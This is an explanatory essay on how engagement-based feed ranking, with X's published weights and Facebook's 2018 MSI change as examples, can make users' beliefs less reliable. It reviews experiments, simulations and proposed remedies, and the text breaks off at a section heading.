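# Designing recommender systems to protect users' epistemic reliability and disclose residual effects

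## How a feed can make its users' beliefs less reliable

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user, usually by predicting how that user will respond. Online shops, video sites, music services and social networks all use them. A social network's main page is a feed, a list of posts that the software puts together each time the user opens the app. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, describe the two classic techniques. Collaborative filtering recommends what similar users chose, while content-based filtering recommends items with features like those of items the same user chose before. Large platforms combine the two. These systems are useful because nobody could read everything that a big network publishes in a day.

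People increasingly read their news on social media, where the order of a feed affects which claims about vaccines, elections or crime they see, and how often. The software that orders the feed therefore plays a part in what they believe. Designers who care about this need to build feeds that do not make users worse at forming true beliefs. They also need to measure the residual effects, which remain after protective measures, and tell users about them. Most commercial feeds have a different aim and use engagement-based ranking, which orders items by the predicted chance that the user will click, watch, like, comment on or share them.

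### From millions of posts to one ordered list

X, formerly Twitter, was the first very large platform to publish much of its ranking code, which makes its "For You" feed a convenient example. The documentation that X (2026) released with the code describes roughly these steps:

1. The system gathers candidates. One component fetches recent posts from accounts the user follows. Another searches everyone else's posts for those that lie closest, in a numerical representation, to the user's own history of likes, replies and other actions. For the 2025 version of the system, Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, put the pool at some 1,700 posts.
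2. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted.
3. A model predicts what this user would do with each remaining post. It gives fifteen probabilities, among them the chance of a like, a reply, a repost, a long look, a block and a report.
4. A weighted sum turns the probabilities into one score.
5. The system lowers the scores of repeated authors, adjusts those of posts from outside the user's network, sorts the list and shows the top of it, after a last check for things like spam and gore.

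The fourth step is the heart of the matter:

score = Σ (weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ))

P(actionᵢ) is the predicted probability that the user takes action i, and weightᵢ is a number that the platform chooses. Facebook's ranking after 2018 also used such weights. X published its weights in August 2026, and *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian press report, lists them. A like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5 and a copied link 20. A tap on "not interested" had a weight of −43.2 and a report −234. The weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of actions, so some readers were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so its probability would hardly affect the score without a large weight.

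To illustrate the sum with invented probabilities, suppose a user has a 4% chance of liking a careful correction of a rumour, a 0.2% chance of replying to it and a 0.02% chance of marking it "not interested". The correction's score on those three actions is 0.020 + 0.010 − 0.009, or about 0.021. The user is less likely to like the rumour itself (3%) and more likely to mark it "not interested" (0.05%), but has a 1.5% chance of replying to it. The rumour's score is 0.015 + 0.075 − 0.022, or about 0.068, so it ranks above the correction. It would still rank higher if it came from an account the user does not follow and the system multiplied its score by 0.75, the published factor for such accounts.

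The formula has no term for whether a post is true. X does label spam, impersonation and breaches of its civic-integrity rules, and these labels can keep a post out of strangers' feeds, but among the posts that pass, truth affects ranking only so far as it changes what people do. In an expert opinion in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann concludes that a model trained on likes and replies learns to favour emotional content, insults and disinformation because these provoke quick reactions. Wiedemann wrote in January 2026, before X released the weights, and describes this mechanism without measuring its effect. The negative weights on feedback such as "not interested" work against it. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, an analysis of the 2023 code, welcomed the high weight on negative feedback because it lets users teach the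 system what they do not want. The net effect depends on the size of the weights, which changes over time. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's reading of the code, reports that the weight on "not interested" had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in December 2026.

### What makes a way of forming beliefs reliable

Judging whether such a feed makes people's beliefs worse requires a standard that does not depend on liking the content of those beliefs. The philosophical theory of process reliabilism, which goes back to Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), provides one. Goldman noticed that wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization produce error much of the time, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce truths. He proposed that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process that caused it, where reliability is, as a first approximation,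 the tendency to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* describes this as a high ratio of true to false beliefs.

Goldman chose, "with some hesitation", to count only events inside a person's nervous system as part of the process that forms a belief, because justification is about how well someone handles the input that reaches them. A feed is part of that input, so it makes sense to include it in the process when judging a feed. Epistemic reliability here therefore means the share of true beliefs among those a person forms by a given process, feed included. The drawback of departing from Goldman is that a user may reason impeccably, and be justified on his terms, while the wider process goes wrong.

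Goldman imagines a demon that arranges the world so that wishful thinking comes true, and asks whether wishful thinking would then be a good way to form beliefs. One reply Goldman considers is to count only how a process performs in a "non-manipulated environment", where nobody has purposefully arranged things to fit or conflict with the beliefs people form. A feed is hard to classify under this definition. Nobody at the platform needs to care what a user believes, but the order of posts depends on the user's reactions, which depend partly on the user's beliefs.

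The second refinement addresses what philosophers call the generality problem. Any belief comes from many processes at once, some broad and some narrow, such as reading, reading X, and reading posts about vaccines on X late at night. Each process produces true beliefs at its own rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* makes a related distinction between global reliability, across all or many uses of a method, and local reliability, in situations close to the one at hand. A feed could easily make its users' beliefs about football results more reliable and their beliefs about vaccines less reliable. The claim that a feed "makes people less reliable" therefore means little without a specified subject and comparison.

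Goldman also explains why changing the evidence is enough to make beliefs less reliable. A belief about a population is better supported by a random or varied sample than by a biased one, because inferences from biased samples go wrong more often. This can happen even when the reasoning is the same and all the evidence is true. For example, a feed that shows a user every burglary in the city, and little else about it, may leave them with a false idea of how dangerous the city is. Each report may be true, so checking posts one at a time would not reveal the problem.

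### Three posts

Suppose a user settles yes-or-no questions by reading three posts and believing what most of them say. If each post is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others, then all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The user is therefore right 64.8% of the time, somewhat more often than any single post, because independent errors tend to cancel. With five posts the figure rises to 68.3%, and with 101 to about 98%.

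If the user starts with an opinion that is right 55% of the time and the feed shows only posts that match it, the majority of the three posts will always match that opinion. A user who still follows the majority will therefore be right 55% of the time. This is nearly ten percentage points lower than before, and lower than if the user had relied on a single post picked at random. Reading more posts no longer helps, since the user would still be right 55% of the time after reading 101 matching posts.

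Real feeds are less extreme. If the feed filtered in this way on half of all questions and gave an independent sample on the rest, the user would be right 59.9% of the time. Engagement also doesn't always favour agreement, since a post that infuriates someone may draw a reply, and X gave a reply ten times the weight of a like. Still, there is some evidence of a pull towards agreement. Bonicalzi and colleagues cite a large 2015 analysis of Facebook in which people saw and shared far more content from their own ideological side than from the other. Both the ranking and people's choice of friends contribute to that imbalance, and the finding describes exposure rather than how many beliefs became false.

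### Repetition, apparent consensus and trust in the list

Repetition can spoil the sample, just as filtering by prior opinion can. Suppose two of the three posts come from the same original source. They always agree, so they always form the majority, and the third post can never change the user's conclusion. The user is now right 60% of the time, no more often than after reading a single post.

| What the three posts are | User is right | All three posts agree |
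|---|---|---|
| Independent of each other | 64.8% | 28% of the time |
| Two from one source, one independent | 60% | 52% |
| All from one source | 60% | 100% |
| All chosen to match the prior opinion | 55% | 100% |

The last column shows what the user can see, which is misleading because the posts agree more as the sample gets worse. Repetition also affects people directly. Psychologists find that a statement tends to seem truer when people have met it before, even if they aren't counting sources.

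X's documentation lists filters for duplicate posts and for reposts of the same content. As described, neither would catch two people repeating the same rumour in their own words. The model also scores each candidate post separately, which keeps scores consistent and lets the system store them, but means a post's score can't reflect whether it is independent of the others in the list. Later steps add some variety. According to Antipov, the system halves the score of each further post by the same author, down to a floor of a quarter, and a separate component moves similar posts apart. Even so, the feed can still show several authors repeating the same mistake.

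Third, a feed can give users false beliefs about what other people think. It selects posts that draw reactions, but they look like a sample of public opinion. If one post in ten takes some view, but such posts reach a user six times as often as the rest, they make up 40% of what the user reads. A user who assumes the feed is representative will overestimate the view's support fourfold. This error can lead to other false beliefs, because people reasonably take wide agreement as some evidence of truth. Bonicalzi and colleagues cite research in which readers took the opinion in a single argumentative piece to represent the consensus on its topic.

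A user may also infer that a post near the top of a feed is there for a good reason. Bonicalzi and colleagues connect this with automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated answer over a human one, and with automation complacency, the habit of accepting such answers without checking. The term "relevance score", which X's documentation uses for a weighted sum of predicted reactions, encourages this inference. *Recommendations with Costly Verification* (2026), an economics paper, models a self-interested recommender whose audience can check its recommendations at a cost that differs from person to person. The recommender decides how often to recommend falsely by weighing what it gains from people who would trust it anyway against the risk of losing those on the margin, who may start to check. The model concerns products, not news, but the same trade-off applies to any feed whose owner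 profits when users take an item on trust.

Users can also make the same inference about themselves. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophical paper on authenticity, argues that opaque filtering can lead them to wrong assumptions about who they are. Someone who sees a stream of angry political videos may conclude "this is what I am like", when the system shows the videos only because they hold attention.

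### Accuracy is one outcome among several

Researchers who study feeds measure many things, and a change in one is easily mistaken for a change in another. Accuracy is the share of a person's beliefs on some subject that are true. The three-post case is about accuracy, which experimenters can measure only where they know the correct answers. A few have measured it for feeds, but most have measured something else.

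Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A calibrated person is right on 70% of the questions they feel 70% sure about. In the three-post case, a user who knows that posts are right 60% of the time, and who takes them to be independent, should be 77% confident when all three agree (all three agree with probability 0.280 and are all right with probability 0.216). In the filtered feed all three always agree, so this user is always 77% confident but right only 55% of the time. The filter therefore lowers the user's accuracy by ten percentage points and makes them overconfident by 22. The overconfidence may be the more serious harm, because confident people stop looking for more evidence.

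Users can agree more or less often without their beliefs changing in accuracy. If two users see separate, independent samples of three posts, they reach the same answer 54.4% of the time. If they see the same three posts, they always agree, but each is still right 64.8% of the time, as with separate samples. A study that finds less disagreement after a change to a feed therefore does not show that users' beliefs became more accurate. It is even weaker evidence of accuracy if it measured affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other.

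Political opinions, such as support for a party or a policy, often cannot be marked right or wrong. A feed that shifts its users' politics has influenced them, and they may have good reason to object, but the shift alone does not show that they know less. Well-being is also distinct from reliability. Bonicalzi and colleagues report links between compulsive use and feelings of regret and anger, but users could be very happy with a feed that repeats their prior opinions and miserable with a more accurate one.

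### Two duties, and the objection from autonomy

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires platforms to do a version of both tasks, reducing harm and disclosing information to users. Its strictest rules apply to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the Union. As Bekavac and Mayer summarise it, Articles 34 and 35 require these platforms to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including risks to civic discourse, elections and public health, and the Act names the design of recommender systems as a factor in these risks. Article 27 requires platforms to disclose the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language. This disclosure covers how the feed works, so a user might learn that a reply counts ten times as much as a like, but not how the feed has affected their beliefs.

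Voluntary disclosure has the same gap. When X published its weights, Social Media Today quoted the company as wanting people to see for themselves "whether the system is fair, and why they see particular content". Pensler's *Auf GitHub* describes a tool released alongside the weights that gives users a file showing how the ranking system has treated their own posts and account. The file helps people who worry about the reach of their posts, but readers get no comparable account of what the selection leaves out. Openness also does not automatically protect users. In the model in *Recommendations with Costly Verification*, greater transparency restrains the recommender under some conditions and leads it to make more false recommendations under others, depending on how the cost of checking varies across the audience.

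The preventive duty faces a deeper objection. To protect its users from false beliefs, it seems a platform must decide which beliefs are false, and a company that does this for hundreds of millions of people threatens their autonomy more than a bad feed does. Bonicalzi and colleagues help clarify this worry. Autonomy can mean the capacity to act on motives one endorses on reflection, or the capacity to respond to good reasons. People also have a right to be treated as capable of informed decisions, and a platform can violate that right even when its attempt to steer them fails. Hidden steering towards true beliefs might leave both capacities intact, or even strengthen them, and still violate the right. Some writers call the general pattern "technological paternalism".

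One answer is that the platform already steers users, because it has to order the 1,700 candidates somehow. Ordering them by predicted replies does not respect anyone's judgment in particular. *Recommended Selves* argues that behavioural signals are a poor guide to users' second-order desires, or what they want to want, so a platform cannot defend an engagement feed as simply giving people their own choice. Bonicalzi and colleagues add that autonomy does not require working everything out alone. People with limited time exercise it partly by deferring to reliable experts, and a feed that selects trustworthy sources can help them do this.

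These replies show that selection is unavoidable, but not that a platform's verdict on truth should govern it. The three-post case illustrates why. Suppose the platform judges each question itself, is right 80% of the time, and shows only posts that match its verdict. Every user is now right 80% of the time, up from 64.8%. But on one question in five, every user is wrong, and nobody has seen a post that might have led them to notice. Under independent sampling, about a third of users are wrong on any question, and the rest can argue with them. People disagree about how much accuracy is worth giving up to keep that safeguard, and the answer depends on how good the platform's judgment is and who can correct it.

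A platform can avoid ruling on any claim by aiming for independent and varied evidence, or by giving users more control. This answers much of the objection, but it depends on posts being right more often than chance. On a subject where the typical post is right only 40% of the time, a user who follows the majority of three independent posts is right 35.2% of the time. A perfectly even-handed feed then does worse than a coin toss, and worse than the feed that gave users their prior opinions back.

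## Facebook's 2018 ranking change: what optimising for engagement costs

The accuracy of the typical post depends partly on the ranking, because people who post for a living learn what it rewards. Facebook's experience after January 2018 is an unusually well-documented example. The company rebuilt its main feed, then called News Feed, around a measure called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), and its own researchers eventually warned that the new ranking favoured divisive and false posts. Their memos later reached journalists, and Hagey and Horwitz (2021) told much of the story in The Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*.

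### How Facebook built the score

During 2017, people commented, liked and reshared less and less on Facebook. They had already been writing fewer posts of their own for years. Staff never fully worked out why, but they suspected that video and other professional content was part of the problem, and they feared that users might eventually leave.

Facebook gave the public a different reason. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018) announced that the feed would favour posts that "spark conversations and meaningful interactions between people". Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research finding that interacting with others was better for well-being than passive viewing, and said he expected people to spend less time on the site. The two reasons are compatible because, as an employee put it in an internal training video, "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for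 them."

The staff who had to choose the weights had little more than a month. According to a CNN story that the television station KVIA republished, they surveyed tens of thousands of users and searched the company's data, then relied on trial and error and their own judgment. Facebook replied that it had drawn on a significant amount of research and tested several versions before launch. Hagey and Horwitz give the resulting points:

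| What a user does with a post | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers then raised or lowered these values depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The emoji value was slightly older than the rest. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merril and Oremus, 2021) reported that Facebook had counted a reaction such as "love" or "angry" as five likes since 2017.

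A comment earned the same points whether it was kind or furious. The news and entertainment site BuzzFeed published a list of things that white people supposedly say, which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If all the comments counted as significant and all the shares came without text, the post earned 545,000 points before multipliers, 480,000 of them from comments. It would have taken 545,000 likes to earn the same total.

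Another component, "downstream MSI", raised a post's ranking if the system predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on or share it. A post could therefore rank high in someone's feed because of how strangers were likely to react.

Facebook also judged its own work by MSI. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) distinguish the goals a company sets its teams from the weights in a ranking formula, because people can mean either when they say that a platform "maximises" something. At Facebook the two coincided. Any fix that reduced comments and reshares would therefore look like a failure on the company's main measure, even if the lost comments were insults.

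### What Facebook's researchers reported

The change did part of what the company wanted. Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments declined more slowly, and tests in August 2018 mostly showed more people using Facebook each day. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal survey of 100,000 people that found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a group that Facebook had kept off it for six months. In one 2018 comparison, the new ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction by 0.5%, but in repeated surveys that summer many users felt that their feeds had got worse.

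The ranking change had a larger effect on the people who supplied the posts. Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, wrote to Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform", and complained that junk science and disturbing news were doing well. A Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement. Peretti had an interest in blaming Facebook, since BuzzFeed's traffic fell 13% in the first half of 2018. The parties' accounts are more credible, because they reflected badly on the parties themselves and the researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India.

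Internal researchers wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violence were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". In 2019, according to the magazine Reason (2021), company data scientists confirmed that posts drawing "angry" reactions were disproportionately likely to include misinformation and low-quality news. Reason objects that plenty of true stories, such as reports of police abuse, deserve anger. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so the extra weight on emoji mostly promoted posts that people loved. Both are fair points about the emoji, but neither applies to the much larger weights on comments and reshares. None of this work measured what readers believed.

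### Which repairs Facebook accepted

In April 2019 a Facebook data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", posts that reach people who neither know nor follow the original author. Facebook then tested weakening downstream MSI for posts about politics and health. Early tests showed that this reduced the spread of false content, and the company made the change in spring 2020.

Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other subjects. By her account, he was open to testing the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." The change stayed limited to where it already applied, to politics and health and in a few countries such as Ethiopia and Myanmar.

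In 2021 Facebook went further for political posts, removing all the weight on predicted comments and shares, according to an internal statement that Cunningham and colleagues quote. Protesters who disputed the US election result had used the platform to organise, and users had said in surveys that they wanted less political content. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of News Feed ranking, said that for sensitive subjects the downsides of engagement measures outweighed the benefits. Facebook also cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero.

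### How Meta ranks now

The company, now called Meta, has since reversed part of this. In January 2025 it announced that it would again treat political posts from accounts people follow much like other posts, using signals such as likes and views.

Meta has also given more weight to user surveys. Facebook and Instagram ask users about individual posts, for instance whether one was worth their time, and train models to predict how everyone else would answer. Meta researchers Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues describe a newer version in *Retentive Relevance*. They showed users of a large, unnamed platform a video they had just been recommended and asked how likely they were to return for more posts like it. They gathered 63,708 answers in 18 countries around the end of 2024, built a model to predict the answers, and used it to adjust scores in the last stage of ranking. In a 14-day experiment,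 the adjustment improved engagement, retention (whether people keep coming back) and content quality.

This is quite different from giving a comment thirty points, but the question is still about return visits, which are in the company's interest, and a user may well intend to come back for more of a rumour. Meta is also trying a slower approach. In an article for the Social Science Research Council, outside researchers describe working with Meta employees on a Facebook feed that responds to volunteers' feedback over months.

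### Engagement compared with what people say they want

Critics of engagement ranking often argue that it exploits impulses people would overrule if they stopped to think. This is hard to show, because a feed full of angry posts may just reflect whom the user chose to follow. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of Twitter designed to deal with this problem.

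In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 US users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each of them. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from. For each tweet, they judged its tone and politics, reported how it made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The effects below compare the engagement list with the chronological one in standard deviations (SD), the typical spread of each measure.

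| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 SD |
| Hostility towards the other political side in political tweets | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's view of the other side after a political tweet | −0.17 SD |
| Reader's view of their own side after a political tweet | +0.08 SD |
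| Wanting to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 SD |

The last two rows matter most for the argument. Overall, users slightly preferred the engagement-ranked tweets, so the ranking is of some use as a guide to their wishes. But on politics it did worse than showing the latest tweets.

Milli and colleagues then built a third list from the same twenty or so tweets, ranked by what each user said they wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement list because the tweets users removed were mostly those from the other political side and those attacking their own. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement list, and users' views of the two sides did not differ significantly from those under engagement ranking. Ranking by stated preference could make beliefs less accurate, as in the three-post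 case where the feed matched the user's prior opinion.

A modified version, which broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, greatly reduced hostility without showing users more tweets from their own side. But the pool held only twenty tweets, half of them from the engagement ranking. With a larger pool, users might have picked civil posts by opponents. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. The study recorded reactions to single tweets, and those reactions may not last.

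### The platforms' reply

Platforms answer that behaviour is better evidence than surveys. People may say they want civil debate because it sounds good, and then scroll past it. Economists have traditionally taken this view too, and usage data supports it up to a point. Cunningham (2023) writes in *Ranking by Engagement* that people with engagement-ranked feeds consistently return more often and spend more time than people with chronological ones. In an internal memo that Gizmodo published, a Facebook employee described the evidence for ranking as "extensive, and nearly universal". But in a 2020 experiment on Facebook, chronological feeds raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70%, probably because the normal ranking also demotes such sources.

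The reply is weaker as a defence of ranking by engagement alone, because what people click today is an imperfect guide even to whether they will return. The review by Cunningham and colleagues, published in a journal in 2025, grew out of a day-long workshop of 18 experts. Most of the organisations represented were large platforms. Many participants believed that using quality signals, such as a clickbait score, raises long-run retention, and the review gives two public examples.

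YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. After three weeks people were watching 0.5% less, but by three months watch time had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook ran roughly the opposite experiment when it removed several quality terms from the ranking of a random group of users. After a month they saw about 0.4% more posts than other users, and after two years they were less active.

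These delays matter because platforms usually decide whether to launch a change after a test of one or two weeks. A test that short would have counted against YouTube's change and in favour of dropping Facebook's quality terms. But both effects are small, and two examples that companies or leaks happened to make public may make the link between quality and retention look more reliable than it is.

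Surveys about single posts are the other signal that the review favours. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by predicting whether people would call them "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Such answers are hard to predict, and one platform reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between its predictions and people's actual answers. The answers also depend heavily on wording. People respond differently when asked whether a post makes them angry and whether it would make others angry. In 2024 the review identified no clear public evidence that ranking by such surveys improves retention. Bakhshi and colleagues have since supplied some, but their two-week experiment is too short to detect delays like YouTube's.

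Platforms can also reply that engagement is only one of their aims. *Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026), a study of EU competition rules for large platforms, lists sixteen objectives that a recommender may serve. The first is independent advice to the user, which serves as the benchmark. Six bring in value immediately, including paid placement and creating space for advertisements. Five build future value, including engagement and retention, and making users dependent on a company's other services. The last four are persuasion on behalf of third parties, ideological influence, public welfare, and the safety of the platform.

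Franck and Peitz warn that outsiders cannot simply infer an objective from a design. For example, giving a comment thirty points in the MSI weights would make sense whether the company wanted happier users or busier ones. The objectives become easier to tell apart when they conflict. In April 2020, Zuckerberg had to choose between less false content and more MSI, and he would accept the fix only if it did not materially reduce MSI.

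### Would a different formula help?

All these rankings add up weighted predictions, so a platform could change the weights or stop adding the predictions together. In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) tested both options in a simulation of X's ranking. They built a simplified version of the 2023 ranking using a collection of 40 million posts about the 2024 US election. They then simulated the spread of 2,500 posts linking to websites with a poor record for accuracy and 2,500 linking to mainstream news, 100 times under each scoring rule.

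They attribute the problem to adding up the weighted predictions, which lets likes stand in for replies. Under the 2023 weights (13.5 for a reply, 0.5 for a like), a 27-point rise in the chance of a like could offset a one-point drop in the chance of a reply. Posts linking to low-credibility sites gain from this because they rely more on quick reactions. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of all replies, reposts and quotes on posts linking to low-credibility sites, compared with 46% on other posts.

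Li and Gao's remedy is a gate that multiplies the ordinary score by a number between 0 and 1:

score = ordinary score × σ((slow − θ) / scale)

"Slow" is the weighted sum for replies and quotes alone, θ is a threshold, and the scale sets how sharply the gate closes. The function σ is a smooth S-shaped curve that is near 0 for very negative inputs and near 1 for large ones. Suppose one post has a 60% chance of a like, a 40% chance of a repost and no chance of a reply, so its ordinary score is 0.70. Another has a 10% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply, and scores 0.59. With θ at 1 and the scale at 0.5, the first post's score falls to 0.08 and the second's to 0.17, so the second now ranks higher.

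In the simulation, the gate reduced low-credibility posts' share of exposure by about 8% at a threshold of 2. Of the 2,083 sets of weights tested, 74% increased that share, and only 1% reduced it by at least half as much as the gate did. X's 2026 weights, which cut the value of a reply to 5, made no significant difference.

Li and Gao show that low-credibility posts get more exposure under a sum than they would under a gate. The paper's title suggests a broader claim, but the average low-credibility post got roughly a third as much exposure as the average mainstream post, both on the real platform and in the simulation.

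A simulation suits that kind of claim because it can change one component and hold everything else constant, which outsiders cannot do on a live platform. This one also reproduced real exposure fairly closely. Low-credibility posts received 22.1% of exposure in the model and 20.6% of recorded views on X. But the simulated users never change their habits, so the result describes only the first effect of a new rule, before anyone reacts to it. Simulated exposure is also only an estimate of what the system would distribute.

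It also concerns sources, and a poor source can be right about a particular claim. When Li and Gao had a language model rate the claims in 400 posts, the gate demoted misleading posts slightly less than the rest. A check against posts that X's users had publicly fact-checked showed the same tendency. Predictions of who will like or reply to a post contain little information about whether its claims are true, so no way of combining them is likely to improve accuracy much. Adding a separate text classifier with a small weight did demote misleading posts, but Li and Gao had only those 400 posts to train it on and offer it as a proof of concept.

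Another difficulty with treating replies as thoughtful is that many may be arguments with posts the user dislikes. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the personal values of US users of X with the values expressed in posts they engaged with. The posts people liked or reposted fitted their values fairly well, with average correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats. The engagement data came from only 149 people.

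Facebook's 2018 ranking change, Meaningful Social Interactions (MSI), rewarded posts for drawing responses that took more effort than a like. It counted a significant comment as thirty likes, and publishers and political parties learned to write posts that people would argue about. If X required predicted replies before it spread a post widely, they would have the same reason to write such posts again. A model that assumes nobody changes what they post cannot estimate how much they would do this.

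## X's feed algorithm: effects that remain after it is switched off

Readers, like publishers, change their habits, most simply by following new accounts, and posts from those accounts keep arriving even if the ranking changes. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found in a field experiment, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, that switching the algorithm on moved people's political opinions, but switching it off did not move them back.

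### How the experiment worked

In the summer of 2023, X offered two feeds. The "Following" tab showed posts from accounts the user followed, newest first. The "For you" tab, the default, reordered those posts, hid some and added others from accounts the user did not follow. The researchers paid people to use one tab or the other, which did not require X's cooperation because any user could choose between them.

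The survey company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. During a first survey in July, a random generator assigned each person to one of the two feeds with equal probability. Participants earned $2.50 for staying on that feed and returning for a second survey an average of seven weeks later. Of the 6,043 people who finished the first survey, 4,965 finished the second.

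Before the experiment, 76% of participants had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the random assignment created two experiments. About half of the 1,206 chronological users switched the algorithm on, and about half of the 3,759 algorithm users switched it off. The rest kept their original feed. In each experiment, the two halves started with the same setting and differed only by chance.

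In the second survey, 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Some participants also installed a browser extension that let the researchers see their setting, and 89% of these were on the assigned feed. The main estimates compare people by assigned feed, whether or not they used it, because excluding those who didn't comply would undermine the random assignment. Estimates for those who complied were very similar. People who had to change feeds were slightly more likely to drop out (22.7% against 20.9%), but a check on how much dropouts could have skewed the results did not change the conclusions.

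### What moved and what did not

The second survey asked participants which policy problems mattered most, what they thought of the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, and how they saw the war in Ukraine. Gauthier and colleagues combined the answers into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 SD in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching it off moved the index 0.02 SD in the same direction, a change statistically indistinguishable from zero.

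The raw answers make the pattern easier to see:

| | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Share of Republican issues among priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Used X no less than before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |

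The first two columns differ by roughly five to seven percentage points in every row. The last two differ by one point or less on the political questions. The Republican issues included inflation, immigration and crime.

An effect of 0.12 SD is small for any one person. It would move someone from the median to about the 55th percentile if the index is normally distributed. The change seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents and hardly at all among Democrats, though the sample was too small to test such differences reliably.

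Neither experiment changed affective polarization, party identification or well-being. *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, a summary from the University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues are easier to change than political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to shift. Piccardi and colleagues did change affective polarization by re-ranking X feeds themselves, but their ranking directly targeted hostile posts.

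The algorithm changed the mix of sources people saw. News organisations accounted for 26.7% of posts in the chronological feed and 11.3% in the algorithmic one, while political activists' share rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. It is reasonable to worry that this shift leaves people less informed, but the study did not test their factual knowledge or check whether the posts were true.

### How followed accounts could preserve the effect

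The browser extension saved the first 100 posts each person would see in either feed. A language model classified the posts, and human annotators checked its work. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one. The share of liberal posts differed much less, at 32.0% and 33.0%. This tilt may predate Elon Musk's purchase of the company. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content after its introduction in 2016.

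The researchers also collected the lists of accounts that 2,387 participants followed. People who switched the algorithm on followed more conservative accounts (+0.17 SD), particularly conservative activists (+0.18 SD), than those who stayed on the chronological feed. They did not follow a larger number of liberal accounts or news outlets. People who switched the algorithm off kept following much the same accounts as those who left it on.

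This suggests a simple explanation for the asymmetry. Suppose the algorithm affects opinions directly, through the posts it picks, and indirectly, through the accounts that people start to follow. Then:

effect of switching on = direct effect + effect of newly followed accounts

effect of switching off = −(direct effect)

Switching the algorithm off removes only its direct effect. If the direct effect is small and the indirect effect is large, the first experiment will show a shift and the second will show almost none.

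Gauthier and colleagues have fairly direct evidence of the indirect effect. The extension recorded both feeds for each person, including the one they were not using. A chronological feed contains only posts from followed accounts, so it shows what a new algorithm user would see after switching back. Among people who had spent seven weeks on the algorithm, the share of posts in that feed from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than among people who had never switched to it (confidence interval 2.6 to 15.5). This was a 60% increase, from roughly 15 posts in a hundred to 24. The groups did not differ in this way before the experiment. The interval is wide because only a minority of participants ran the extension.

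The random assignment shows that the algorithm changed both whom people followed and what they thought, but not that the first change caused the second. People may also remember an argument they read in the "For you" tab and go on believing it without following its author. This would produce the same asymmetry, and unfollowing accounts would not reverse it.

### Whether the two experiments can be joined

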